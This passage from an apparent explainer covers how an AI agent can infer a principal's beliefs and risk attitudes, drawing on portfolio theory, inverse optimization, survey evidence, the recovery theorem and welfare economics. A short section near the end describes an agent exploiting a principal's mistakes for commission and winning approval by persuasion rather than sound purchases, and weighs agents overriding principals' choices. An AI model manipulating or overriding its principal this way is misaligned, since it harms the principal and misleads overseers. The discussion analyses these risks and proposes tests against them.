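If the agent then gets reliable evidence that the returns will be 7% and 3.75%, it will raise the electricity holding to 60% for all three. That is right for the pessimist, but it leaves the employee with a total exposure of 80% and puts most of the objector's savings into companies they refuse to own.

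Practitioners do interpret holdings this way. Abou Rjaily and colleagues calculate implied returns from any starting portfolio, including a fund manager's own. When the portfolio isn't optimal in their model, they conclude that the investor believes some risks specific to individual assets earn a reward. This may often be true of a professional manager paid to beat a benchmark. A job, a house or a principle is more likely to explain why a private client's portfolio differs from the model's optimum.

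Fear of a crash causes a similar error, because Σ is a poor measure of extreme losses. Kolm and colleagues cite a study that simulated about a million years of trading with a common model that, like Black–Litterman, assumes normally distributed shocks. No simulated century contained a fall close in size to the three largest in the Dow Jones index during the twentieth century. A principal who holds few shares because they take such falls seriously will appear to expect low average returns.

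The model can accommodate all of these principals if the agent knows about them. Kolm and colleagues point out that a manager can still take the starting returns from the market and apply constraints when choosing the holdings. An ethical exclusion can be one of those constraints, and outside income can be included in *c*. But the holdings don't show which correction to make, since the pessimist and the employee own the same portfolio. The agent could ask, "If you were sure that these funds would return 7% and 3.75% more than cash, how much of each would you hold?" The pessimist would put 60% in the electricity fund, the employee 40% and the objector nothing.

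### Inverse optimization

Reverse optimization is a special case of *inverse optimization*, which looks for the unknown parts of a problem that would make an observed decision the best one. Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2012), in *Inverse Optimization*, rebuilt the Black–Litterman model on this basis. The original blend can also be written as the μ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

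(μ − Π)′(τΣ)⁻¹(μ − Π) + (*Q* − *P*μ)′Ω⁻¹(*Q* − *P*μ)

The first term penalises expected returns under which the market portfolio would no longer be the best choice, and the second penalises departures from the views. In this form, the problem no longer requires treating Σ as known. Bertsimas and colleagues let investors state views about volatility as well as returns, and extended the approach to other measures of risk. In simulations and tests on historical data, their portfolios often had a better balance of risk and return than the Black–Litterman ones and were hurt less by wrong views. These tests compare portfolio performance and don't check whether the inferred returns match what any investor believes.

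Others have solved for the investor's attitude to risk, δ, instead. *Inverse Portfolio Optimization with Synthetic Investor Data* (2025) infers it from the holdings of artificial investors, and notes that finance has far less work of this kind than other fields. Since holdings determine only the ratio of expected returns to δ, solving for δ requires expected returns from another source. If those returns are the analyst's estimates and not the investor's, an investor who is more optimistic than the analyst will appear more tolerant of risk than they are.

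### Views from language models

The Black–Litterman model doesn't specify where views come from, and analysts often supply them by informal judgement. Chen and colleagues derived views from the target prices that analysts publish for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Between 1999 and 2010, these prices implied an average return of about 20% over the next year, which was far too high to use directly. But earlier research had found that analysts were good at ranking companies within an industry, so Chen and colleagues used only relative views, such as one company doing better than another in the same sector. The resulting portfolios beat the index.

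Recent work gets views from language models instead of analysts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating LLM-Generated Views into Mean-Variance Optimization Using the Black-Litterman Model*, gave four small models two weeks of daily returns for each of 50 large American companies and asked them to predict returns for the next two weeks. They repeated each question, took the average answer as the view and used the variance of the answers as Ω. They tested the portfolios on prices from June 2024 to February 2025.

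| Portfolio | Annualised growth | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Views from Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 2.18 |
| Equal amounts of all 50 shares | 36% | 2.51 |
| Views from Qwen 2 7B | 15% | 0.60 |
| S&P 500 index | 12% | 0.72 |
| Mean-variance without views | −2% | 0.01 |
| Views from GPT-4o mini | −13% | −0.51 |
| Views from Gemma 7B | −26% | −1.48 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that such views can substantially improve performance. The results are weak evidence for this, since two of the four models lost money and buying equal amounts of every share gave the best return for its risk. The test lasted only eight months and used the companies that were largest in March 2025, after the test had ended, which favours companies whose shares rose during it. Much stronger models are now available, but they would need a longer and cleaner test.

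Lee and colleagues measure confidence by the variance of a model's repeated answers, but this shows how consistent the model is, which may have little to do with how accurate it is. In the two-fund example, a model that answered 3% every time would have an Ω of zero. The agent would then accept the forecast completely and cut the electricity holding from 60% to 20%, even if the forecast was a guess.

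Florencio proposes a more transparent system, so far only in theory. Small neural networks assess a company's valuation, earnings and financial health, and explicit rules combine these assessments into probabilities that the company is "bullish", "bearish" or "neutral". The view's return is the average of the returns assigned to the three ratings, weighted by these probabilities, and its variance depends on how evenly the probabilities are spread. The system assigns a neutral rating the implied return Π, which leaves the portfolio unchanged, but it assigns a bullish rating a fixed return, say 10%. An agent that assumes a δ of 2.5 will then buy more of the electricity fund, because the fund's implied return is 7%, but an agent that assumes a δ of 5 will sell on the same rating, because the implied return is 14%.

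Both systems supply an outside forecast, which suits an agent that knows more about companies than its principal does. Neither includes a step for learning the principal's attitude to risk or the reasons for their holdings.

### What investors say and what they hold

Reverse optimization assumes that people's holdings follow closely from their expectations. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues tested this assumption with clients of Vanguard, a large American investment company, in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2019). They collected 46,419 survey responses between February 2017 and June 2020 and matched them with respondents' accounts, which held about $520,000 on average. Few of the people they contacted replied, and those who did were wealthier and traded more than those who didn't.

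Investors' expectations were only weakly related to their holdings. Those who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year had 0.69 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares. In the mean-variance model, this slope should equal 1/(δ × the variance of share returns). Shares have historically had a volatility of about 20%, or a variance of 0.04, so an investor with a δ of 4 should have a slope of 6.25. A slope of 0.69 would require a δ of 36, while experiments usually find values between 3 and 10.

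Very high risk aversion can't explain this, because people would then hold hardly any shares. With an expected excess return of 6%, someone with a δ of 30 would put 5% of their portfolio in shares. The average respondent held 67.5%, which would imply a δ of about 2.2. No single δ fits both how much people hold in shares and how their holdings vary with their expectations.

Part of the gap comes from noise in the survey answers. Giglio and colleagues asked about expected returns in two ways, and the slope rose to 1.18 when they used one answer to correct errors in the other. Habits and obstacles explain much of the rest. The slope was 0.74 among people who rarely traded and 1.76 among those who traded most. It reached about 3.6 for investors with tax-advantaged accounts who often traded and checked their accounts and were extremely confident in their forecasts. That estimate is imprecise,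 but it corresponds to a δ of about 7, which is within the normal range.

Changes in investors' expectations also predicted what they bought or sold when they traded, but not when they would trade. Some holdings hardly reflect the investor's beliefs. Giglio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 89% of Vanguard clients whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension plan still had everything in the default fund a year later. Anyone applying reverse optimization to those holdings would read the employer's choice of fund as the employee's forecast.

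These errors are large enough to mislead an agent. If two principals' expected returns differ by five percentage points, their shareholdings would differ by about 6 points on average at the corrected slope of 1.18. An agent that assumes a δ of 4 would infer from those holdings that their expectations differ by less than one point. Asking the principals what they expect would probably be more informative, despite the weaknesses of survey answers. Fear of a crash is worth asking about separately, because Giglio and colleagues found that holdings were more closely related to the perceived chance of a large fall than to the perceived variance.

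### Separating beliefs from risk attitudes in market prices

Market prices combine belief and value, as the price of outage cover does. A *state price* is the price today of one dollar that will be paid only in a particular state. In the outage example, a principal who will pay at most 10 dollars for 100 dollars of cover puts a state price of 0.10 on an outage. Analysts can work out state prices for the stock market from options, which are contracts whose payout depends on where the market ends up.

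In *The Recovery Theorem*, Ross (2015) notes that insurance against a 25% fall in the American market within a month costs more than the historical frequency of such falls would justify. Either investors think a crash is more likely than it has been in the past, or they value money in a crash very highly. Ross proved that, under certain conditions, prices alone are enough to separate these explanations, which economists had thought impossible.

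In a simple example of his method, each year is either normal or a slump, and the table shows what investors pay today for a dollar next year.

| This year | Price of a dollar if next year is normal | Price of a dollar if next year is a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Slump | 0.09 | 0.72 |

Ross assumes that each price has the form

price(*i*, *j*) = β · (*m*ⱼ / *m*ᵢ) · *f*(*i*, *j*),

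where *i* is this year's state, *j* is next year's, *f* is the probability that investors give to the change, *m* is the value of a dollar in each state and β is a discount factor. There are four prices and four unknowns, namely two probabilities, the relative value of a dollar in a slump, and β.

We can solve for them by finding an asset whose price is always the same fraction of its payment in the current state. One such asset pays 1 dollar in a normal year and 50 cents in a slump. It costs 0.81 + 0.18 · 0.5 = 0.90 in a normal year and 0.09 + 0.72 · 0.5 = 0.45 in a slump, which is 90% of the current payment each time. Investors value its payments equally in both states, so its price reflects only the discount for waiting. β is therefore 0.9, and a dollar is worth twice as much in a slump as in a normal year. The probability that a slump follows a normal year is then 0.18 / (0.9 · 2) = 10%.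 An analyst who ignored the extra value of a dollar in a slump would have divided 0.18 by the total of 0.99 and got 18%.

Ross proves that exactly one such asset exists if prices allow no risk-free profit and the economy can eventually get from any state to any other. The observer also needs prices from every starting state, but the economy is in only one state at a time. Ross estimated the missing prices from options with different expiry dates, using S&P 500 data from 27 April 2011, and presented this as an illustration rather than a full test.

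One consequence of the theorem suggests that its assumptions are too strong. If the interest rate is the same in every state, an ordinary bond has the required property, because it pays the same in every state and always costs the same. The method then implies that a dollar is equally valuable in every state, so investors don't mind risk. Ross acknowledges that this looks strange and attributes it to the model's finite number of states.

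Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, object to Ross's formula for prices. In general, the value of a dollar next year could depend in any way on both this year's state and next year's, which adds more unknowns than the prices can determine. Ross's formula rules out most of these possibilities. In particular, it requires investors to discount by the same β whenever the state doesn't change, in slumps as well as in normal years.

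This requirement fails in some widely used models, such as those in which investors also care about news of their long-run prospects. Someone in a slump hopes that it will end, so another year of it is bad news and makes money more valuable. The prices in the table fit such investors just as well:

| | Ross's method | Investors who care about long-run news |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a slump follows a normal year | 10% | 5.3% |
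| Chance that a slump continues | 80% | 67% |
| Value of a dollar in a slump, relative to a normal year | 2 | 4 |
| Discount factor if a normal year follows a normal year | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Discount factor if a slump follows a slump | 0.90 | 1.08 |

If the right-hand column is true, Ross's method nearly doubles the probability of a slump. Borovička and colleagues show that in such cases the method recovers a distorted probability that includes investors' long-term attitude to risk. Ross says in a footnote that this family of preferences satisfies his condition, but Borovička and colleagues derive the extra component that his condition excludes. They also review evidence from bond and share prices suggesting that this component is large in real markets. An observer who took the recovered probabilities for investors' beliefs would therefore misjudge how much risk investors are willing to bear.

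*Generalized Recovery* (2015) relaxes a different assumption, Ross's requirement that the same probabilities of change apply every year. It makes no assumption about the probabilities and shows that recovery is possible when analysts can observe prices for more future dates than there are states. It still solves for a single discount rate and a value of money in each state, so the objection about long-run news remains.

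Even a perfect version of the method would recover only the market's belief. Individual investors differ widely, so an agent would still have to ask its own principal what they expect. In the survey by Giglio and colleagues, a tenth of the responses forecast a return of −1% or less over the next year and a tenth forecast 10% or more. Changes in the average forecast over time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in forecasts.

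## Writing the goal and acting when several explanations remain

An agent may have to act while more than one belief–utility pair is still possible. It may question its principal and offer new choices but get unclear answers, or the insurer may want a decision before the agent can ask anything.

### Checking whether the explanations disagree

The agent can start by listing the pairs that fit and using its own information to work out what each option is worth under each pair. If the same option is best under all of them, it can go ahead. In the outage example, where the true probability is 1%, the cover is worth 1 dollar under pair A and 10 dollars under pair B. Whichever pair is right, the agent should buy at 50 cents and refuse at 12 dollars. It needs more information only if the price is between 1 and 10 dollars.

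The agent can drop any option that is worse than some other option under every pair. Bellot and colleagues use the same test to predict decisions. If a second insurer offers the same cover at 6, the agent can rule that offer out before it knows whether to buy at 5.

The builder has to limit the list of explanations. A probability of 0.1%, with money worth 111 times as much in an outage, also fits the principal's purchases, and under that pair the agent should buy even at 12. Someone has to decide which values are plausible for a human being, and according to Armstrong and Mindermann, observation can't supply normative assumptions like this one. They regard the problem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

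### Predictions that hold for every fitting reward

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) examines when a prediction about new conditions is the same for every reward function that fits the data, using the kind of model in the generator example. It confirms that the prediction is the same if the new conditions add a fixed amount, known in advance, to the reward for an action, or if they remove an action without changing what the other actions do. But predictions generally depend on which reward function is right if rewards change by a percentage or actions start to have different effects.

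For example, the table shows how often the generator's owner would try it during an outage if they are the optimistic principal (who believes the chance of success is 50% and values success at 4), the needy one (25%, valued at 8), or someone with the optimist's belief and the shaped reward of 1 per attempt.

| Change | Optimistic principal | Shaped reward | Needy principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
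| A bonus of 0.5 for each attempt | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| A bonus of 2 for each successful start | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| Immediate reward for an attempt halved | 82% | 62% | 82% |

Halving the immediate reward reduces the penalty for each attempt, which is 1 for both principals. Under the shaped reward, it makes attempts less enjoyable, so the prediction moves the other way. With the bonus for success, the two explanations that share a belief agree, but the needy principal expects to earn the bonus less often. The results of Kalouptsidi and colleagues cover every fitting reward, but they assume that the principal's beliefs about what actions do are correct, so they don't cover every fitting belief–utility pair.

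These differences can matter in practice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues examined a model of how American landowners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some costs of changing land use to zero because planting data couldn't determine them. Land sale prices showed that this was wrong. The original and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertilizer tax, they predicted responses in opposite directions.

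In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) replace the unknown reward with the logarithm of the principal's own choice probabilities. Every reward that fits the principal's choices differs from this substitute only by shaping terms, which change the value of all policies by the same amount. The substitute therefore gives the correct difference in value to the principal between any two policies.

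The method works only with the transition probabilities and discount factor that produced the behaviour. The agent can therefore use these results safely when it shares its principal's beliefs, but not when its job is to correct those beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe the two sets of results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

### Acting when the explanations disagree

If the cover costs 5, buying it is worth −4 under pair A and 5.5 under pair B, measured in normal-times dollars. The agent can decide whether to buy in several ways.

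The agent can copy the principal, who would buy. The agent then doesn't have to infer the principal's beliefs or needs, the principal can foresee what the agent will do, and the agent's own mistakes about outages do no harm. But if pair A is right, the agent wastes money on every purchase. Copying also doesn't help with offers the principal has never faced.

Alternatively, the agent can keep the principal's utility and use its own probability. The principal would presumably want this if they knew the odds, and it is the best rule if the agent knows both the true odds and the right pair. Here the agent would have to guess the pair. It would miss cover worth 5.5 if it wrongly assumed A, and lose 4 if it wrongly assumed B.

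An agent that can't choose between the pairs can weigh them. If it gives pair B a weight of *w*, buying is worth

5.5*w* − 4(1 − *w*) = 9.5*w* − 4,

so it should buy if *w* is more than 4/9.5, or about 0.42. With equal weights, buying is worth 0.75. The purchases themselves can't supply the weights, because both pairs predict them equally well. The agent needs other evidence, such as how often similar customers overestimate the risk of an outage.

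A cautious agent may prefer to limit its worst-case loss, but the right choice then depends on what it measures the loss against. If it compares each action with doing nothing, it should decline, because buying can lose 4 and declining can lose nothing. If it compares each action with the best action under each pair, it should buy, because buying loses at most 4 and declining loses up to 5.5. Armstrong and Mindermann use this second measure, called regret, but the amounts are small here because only two pairs remain. If the insurer sells partial cover, the agent can buy $58 of cover for $2.90, which limits its regret to about 2.3 under either pair.

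Finally, the agent can ask. With equal weights and an answer that settles the matter, it will decline half the time and gain 5.5 the other half, an average of 2.75. Without asking, it would expect 0.75, so asking is worth up to 2 dollars. The agent should ask if the principal would value the time and annoyance of answering at less than that.

Asking is worth less when the agent is already fairly sure or the answer is unreliable. With a weight of 0.9 on pair B, asking is worth only $0.40. With equal weights, an answer that is right 80% of the time is worth about $1, and one that is right less than 58% of the time is worth nothing, because the agent would buy regardless of the answer. But the agent can reuse a good answer. If the insurer makes the same offer every day for a month, settling the question on the first day is worth up to $60. If the offer will expire before the principal can reply,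 the agent should buy once and ask afterwards.

### Putting two explanations on one scale

All these sums assume that a dollar in normal times is worth the same to the principal under both pairs. The principal's choices can't confirm this, because multiplying every utility in pair B by ten wouldn't change which choices that pair predicts. The table shows what happens if the agent uses a different unit to compare the pairs.

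| | A dollar in normal times | A dollar paid whether or not the power fails | A dollar in an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of buying under A | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Value of buying under B | 5.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Weight on B needed to buy | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Value of buying at equal weights | 0.75 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| Value of asking at equal weights | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |

If the unit is a dollar in an outage, an agent with equal weights should decline the cover. Declining also becomes the choice that minimises regret, because it now risks a regret of only 0.5.

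Either scale could be right, depending on why money is worth eleven times as much in an outage under pair B. The principal may urgently need a hotel room during an outage. Normal dollars are then the natural unit, since the two pairs differ only about the outage. But the principal may instead be so comfortable in normal times that ten dollars hardly matter to them, in which case it makes more sense to hold the value of an outage dollar fixed. The builder has to choose a scale and explain the choice. Checking whether the same act is best under every pair doesn't require a common scale, which is a good reason to do that first.

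### Whose beliefs should count

An agent that corrects its principal's beliefs will sometimes refuse to do what the principal would have done, because the principal would supposedly agree if they knew more. Economists have long argued about this step, because governments also make decisions for people who may be misinformed.

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, defend correcting for people's mistakes when inferring what they want. They argue that people's preferences are "revealed in behavior, even if they are not implemented by behavior". Their method first infers a person's beliefs from bets on something in which the person has no other stake. If those beliefs differ from the objective probabilities, the analyst looks for a general account of the mistake, which can then be used to interpret the person's other choices.

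Kőszegi and Rabin give an example with coin tosses in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*. After three heads in a row, a woman prefers a gamble that pays 85 dollars on heads and 120 on tails to one that pays 120 on heads and 90 on tails. After three tails, she makes the opposite kind of choice. If she has seen no tosses, she takes the gamble with the higher total. The best explanation is the gambler's fallacy: she believes the other side is "due".

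Now she chooses between gambles on fruit. After three heads, she prefers a gamble that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she wrongly expects tails, she has accepted less fruit to get oranges. We can conclude that she likes oranges better, so someone choosing for her should pick oranges. An analyst who ignored her mistake could not have worked this out.

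An agent could try something similar by asking the principal to bet on outages in a distant town. If they bet as if the chance there were 10% when the recorded rate is 1%, they probably overestimate outages at home too, which favours pair A. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the coin tosses, because people know more about their own street than about a distant town.

Critics worry that planners who use such methods will impose their own values. Köszegi and Rabin reply that the values come from the person's own behaviour, and that in most of their examples the method doesn't rule out any option in advance. They add that anyone who chooses for someone else must make assumptions that behaviour can't test. For example, a person who always picks cake over a painful death might still be happiest if death were imposed on them without a choice, and only common sense, not their choices,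 rules this out. A milder version of the problem applies to AI agents, because a principal may care about making a decision themselves as well as about its outcome, and their past purchases don't show how they would feel about an agent taking over.

Bernheim, another economist, sees "serious conceptual difficulties" in inferring people's well-being from their choices. He and Antonio Rangel prefer to define welfare directly in terms of choice, without referring to underlying aims. An agent that accepts this view can't override a purchase by appealing to what the principal really wants. It can still tell the principal the odds, and if they then refuse the cover at 5, the agent has a new choice to follow. Meanwhile, applied economists have used models of people who pursue their own ends imperfectly. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*,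 writes that the value of this approach no longer needs "to be taken on faith".

Correction is harder to justify when the mistake concerns the person's own future wants. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts said how much they would pay for a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were satiated when asked offered significantly less than those who were deprived, although the future situation was the same. A principal in a warm, well-lit house may likewise underestimate how much they would need money in an outage. The agent has no official record it can use to correct that estimate, so it would do better to remind the principal of the last outage and let them decide. The case for overriding a belief is much stronger when the belief concerns the outside world and the agent has a good record of being right.

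### When the agent is wrong or has its own interests

Even an agent with good records can be wrong about a particular house. The operator's 1% may be an average for the region, while the principal has noticed a tree leaning on the power line to their street. If pair A is right and the true chance is 10%, cover at a price of 5 is worth +5, and an agent that "corrects" the belief to 1% will lose that gain.

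The agent should therefore treat the principal's belief as evidence. Under pair A, cover at 5 is worth buying if the chance of an outage is above 5%. If the agent is unsure whether that chance is 1% or the principal's 10%, it should buy if it thinks the principal's figure is more than 44% likely to be right. It can also check the figures against events. If the chance of an outage were 10% each day, only about one month in 25 would pass without any.

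Another danger is that the agent may profit from the principal's mistakes, because the methods that help it correct a false belief also give it the information it needs to exploit one. Under pair A, the principal will pay up to 10 dollars for cover that is worth 1. An agent that earns a commission could recommend the cover at 9 dollars, and the principal would agree. If the agent persuaded them that the chance of an outage was 20%, they would pay up to 20. *Steering Fallible Consumers*, a paper summarised on Botond Koszegi's Home Page, studies online intermediaries that direct people towards products they are likely to buy. It finds that steering based on good information about a consumer's mistakes is typically harmful, "sometimes extremely so".

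The same thing can happen without a commission. If developers reward an agent for its principal's approval, the agent can earn it by buying sensibly or by convincing the principal that whatever it bought was sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that separating a person's reward from their way of planning could help define manipulation. On their account, an agent manipulates or overrides a person when it pushes them into situations where their usual behaviour serves their own goals very badly.

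Developers can reduce the risk by judging purchases by the outages that occur rather than by the principal's satisfaction. The agent should also show where its figures come from and record what the principal believed before and after each conversation. Developers can also test the agent by reversing its incentive. If it estimates a higher chance of an outage when it earns money from selling cover than when it earns money from cancelling cover, they shouldn't trust the estimate.

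### Principals who agree for opposite reasons

When an agent acts for a family or a board, its principals may all favour the same option for incompatible reasons. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a backup battery. A new plan would give Ann all of the battery's power during outages and Ben all of it at other times. Compared with an equal split, the plan is worth 9 to Ann during an outage and −1 at other times. For Ben, these values are reversed.

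| | Chance of an outage, in their view | Value of the plan, in their view | Value if the true chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20% | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Ben | 1% | +0.9 | +0.9 |

Both people want the plan only because they disagree about how likely an outage is. If they agreed on the probability, whatever it was, one would expect to lose exactly what the other expected to gain. An agent that treated their unanimous vote as evidence of a shared goal would be wrong about what each of them wants.

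In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler give the example of a duel that two gentlemen both want because each expects to win. They propose that a group should be bound by unanimous preferences only when its members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a group that maximises expected utility and follows this rule must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities.

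This separates beliefs from tastes, but averaging beliefs is a poor method when one is known to be wrong. The average of Ann's and Ben's figures is 10.5%, ten times the operator's. An agent with good records should first tell them both the operator's figure. If Ann accepts it, she will withdraw her support. If she still expects more outages than Ben does, the agent faces a real conflict. Letting two informed adults take opposite sides of a bet has some merit, but the agent shouldn't describe the plan as good for both of them.

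### The written specification

"Keep the house covered against outages" and "buy cover at any price up to 10" are both bad ways to write the goal, because each mixes what the principal wants with what they expected when they gave the instruction. The agent then can't tell what to change when it learns something new. A better specification lists ends and factual assumptions separately, and records where each came from and who may revise it.

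| Entry | Source | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|
| Money in an outage is worth *m* times as much as at other times, where *m* is 1 or 11 | The principal's purchases, combined with the two possible beliefs | The principal |
| The two values of *m* have equal weight, measured in dollars of normal times | The builder's judgement | The builder, with the principal's consent |
| The chance of an outage tomorrow is 1% | The grid operator's records | The agent, which must tell the principal |
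| The policy pays 100 dollars after any outage | The insurer's terms | The agent, if the terms change |
| What the principal believed when they bought cover | The principal's answer, once they give one | The principal, who may correct it |
| The agent may spend up to 10 dollars a day without asking | The principal's instruction | The principal |

The principal's old belief belongs in the specification because the estimate of *m* depends on it. If the principal later says they had put the chance at 2%, the agent should change *m* to about 5.4, but if the operator's figure changes, *m* should stay the same. An agent that stored only the final value of *m* could not tell these cases apart.

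The builder can then test the agent with cases where a fact changes but what the principal wants does not. If the principal has confirmed that *m* is 11, the agent should respond as follows.

| What changes | Highest price the agent should pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| The operator's figure rises to 5% | 37 |
| The operator's figure falls to 0.1% | About 1.10 |
| The policy turns out to exclude storms, which cause half of all outages | 5 |
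| The principal reads a false report that the chance is 20% | 10, and the agent explains the error |

An agent that keeps paying 10 in every case has learned the principal's habit instead of their goal. An agent that pays more after the false report is following the principal's beliefs when it should use its own information.

Some facts affect *m* itself. If the principal buys a battery that keeps their medicine cold, they will need less money in an outage, even though they care about the medicine just as much. A builder who knows why the money matters can write the end as "keep the medicine cold and have somewhere warm to sleep". The agent can then revise *m* when circumstances change. This makes the agent more useful but leaves more of the principal's life to its judgement, so the principal should approve the wording.

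The tests should also include a case in which the principal's goal changes but the facts do not. Suppose the principal says that from now on they would rather sit in the dark than pay for a hotel. The agent should lower *m* without asking for evidence and keep its estimate of the chance of an outage at 1%.
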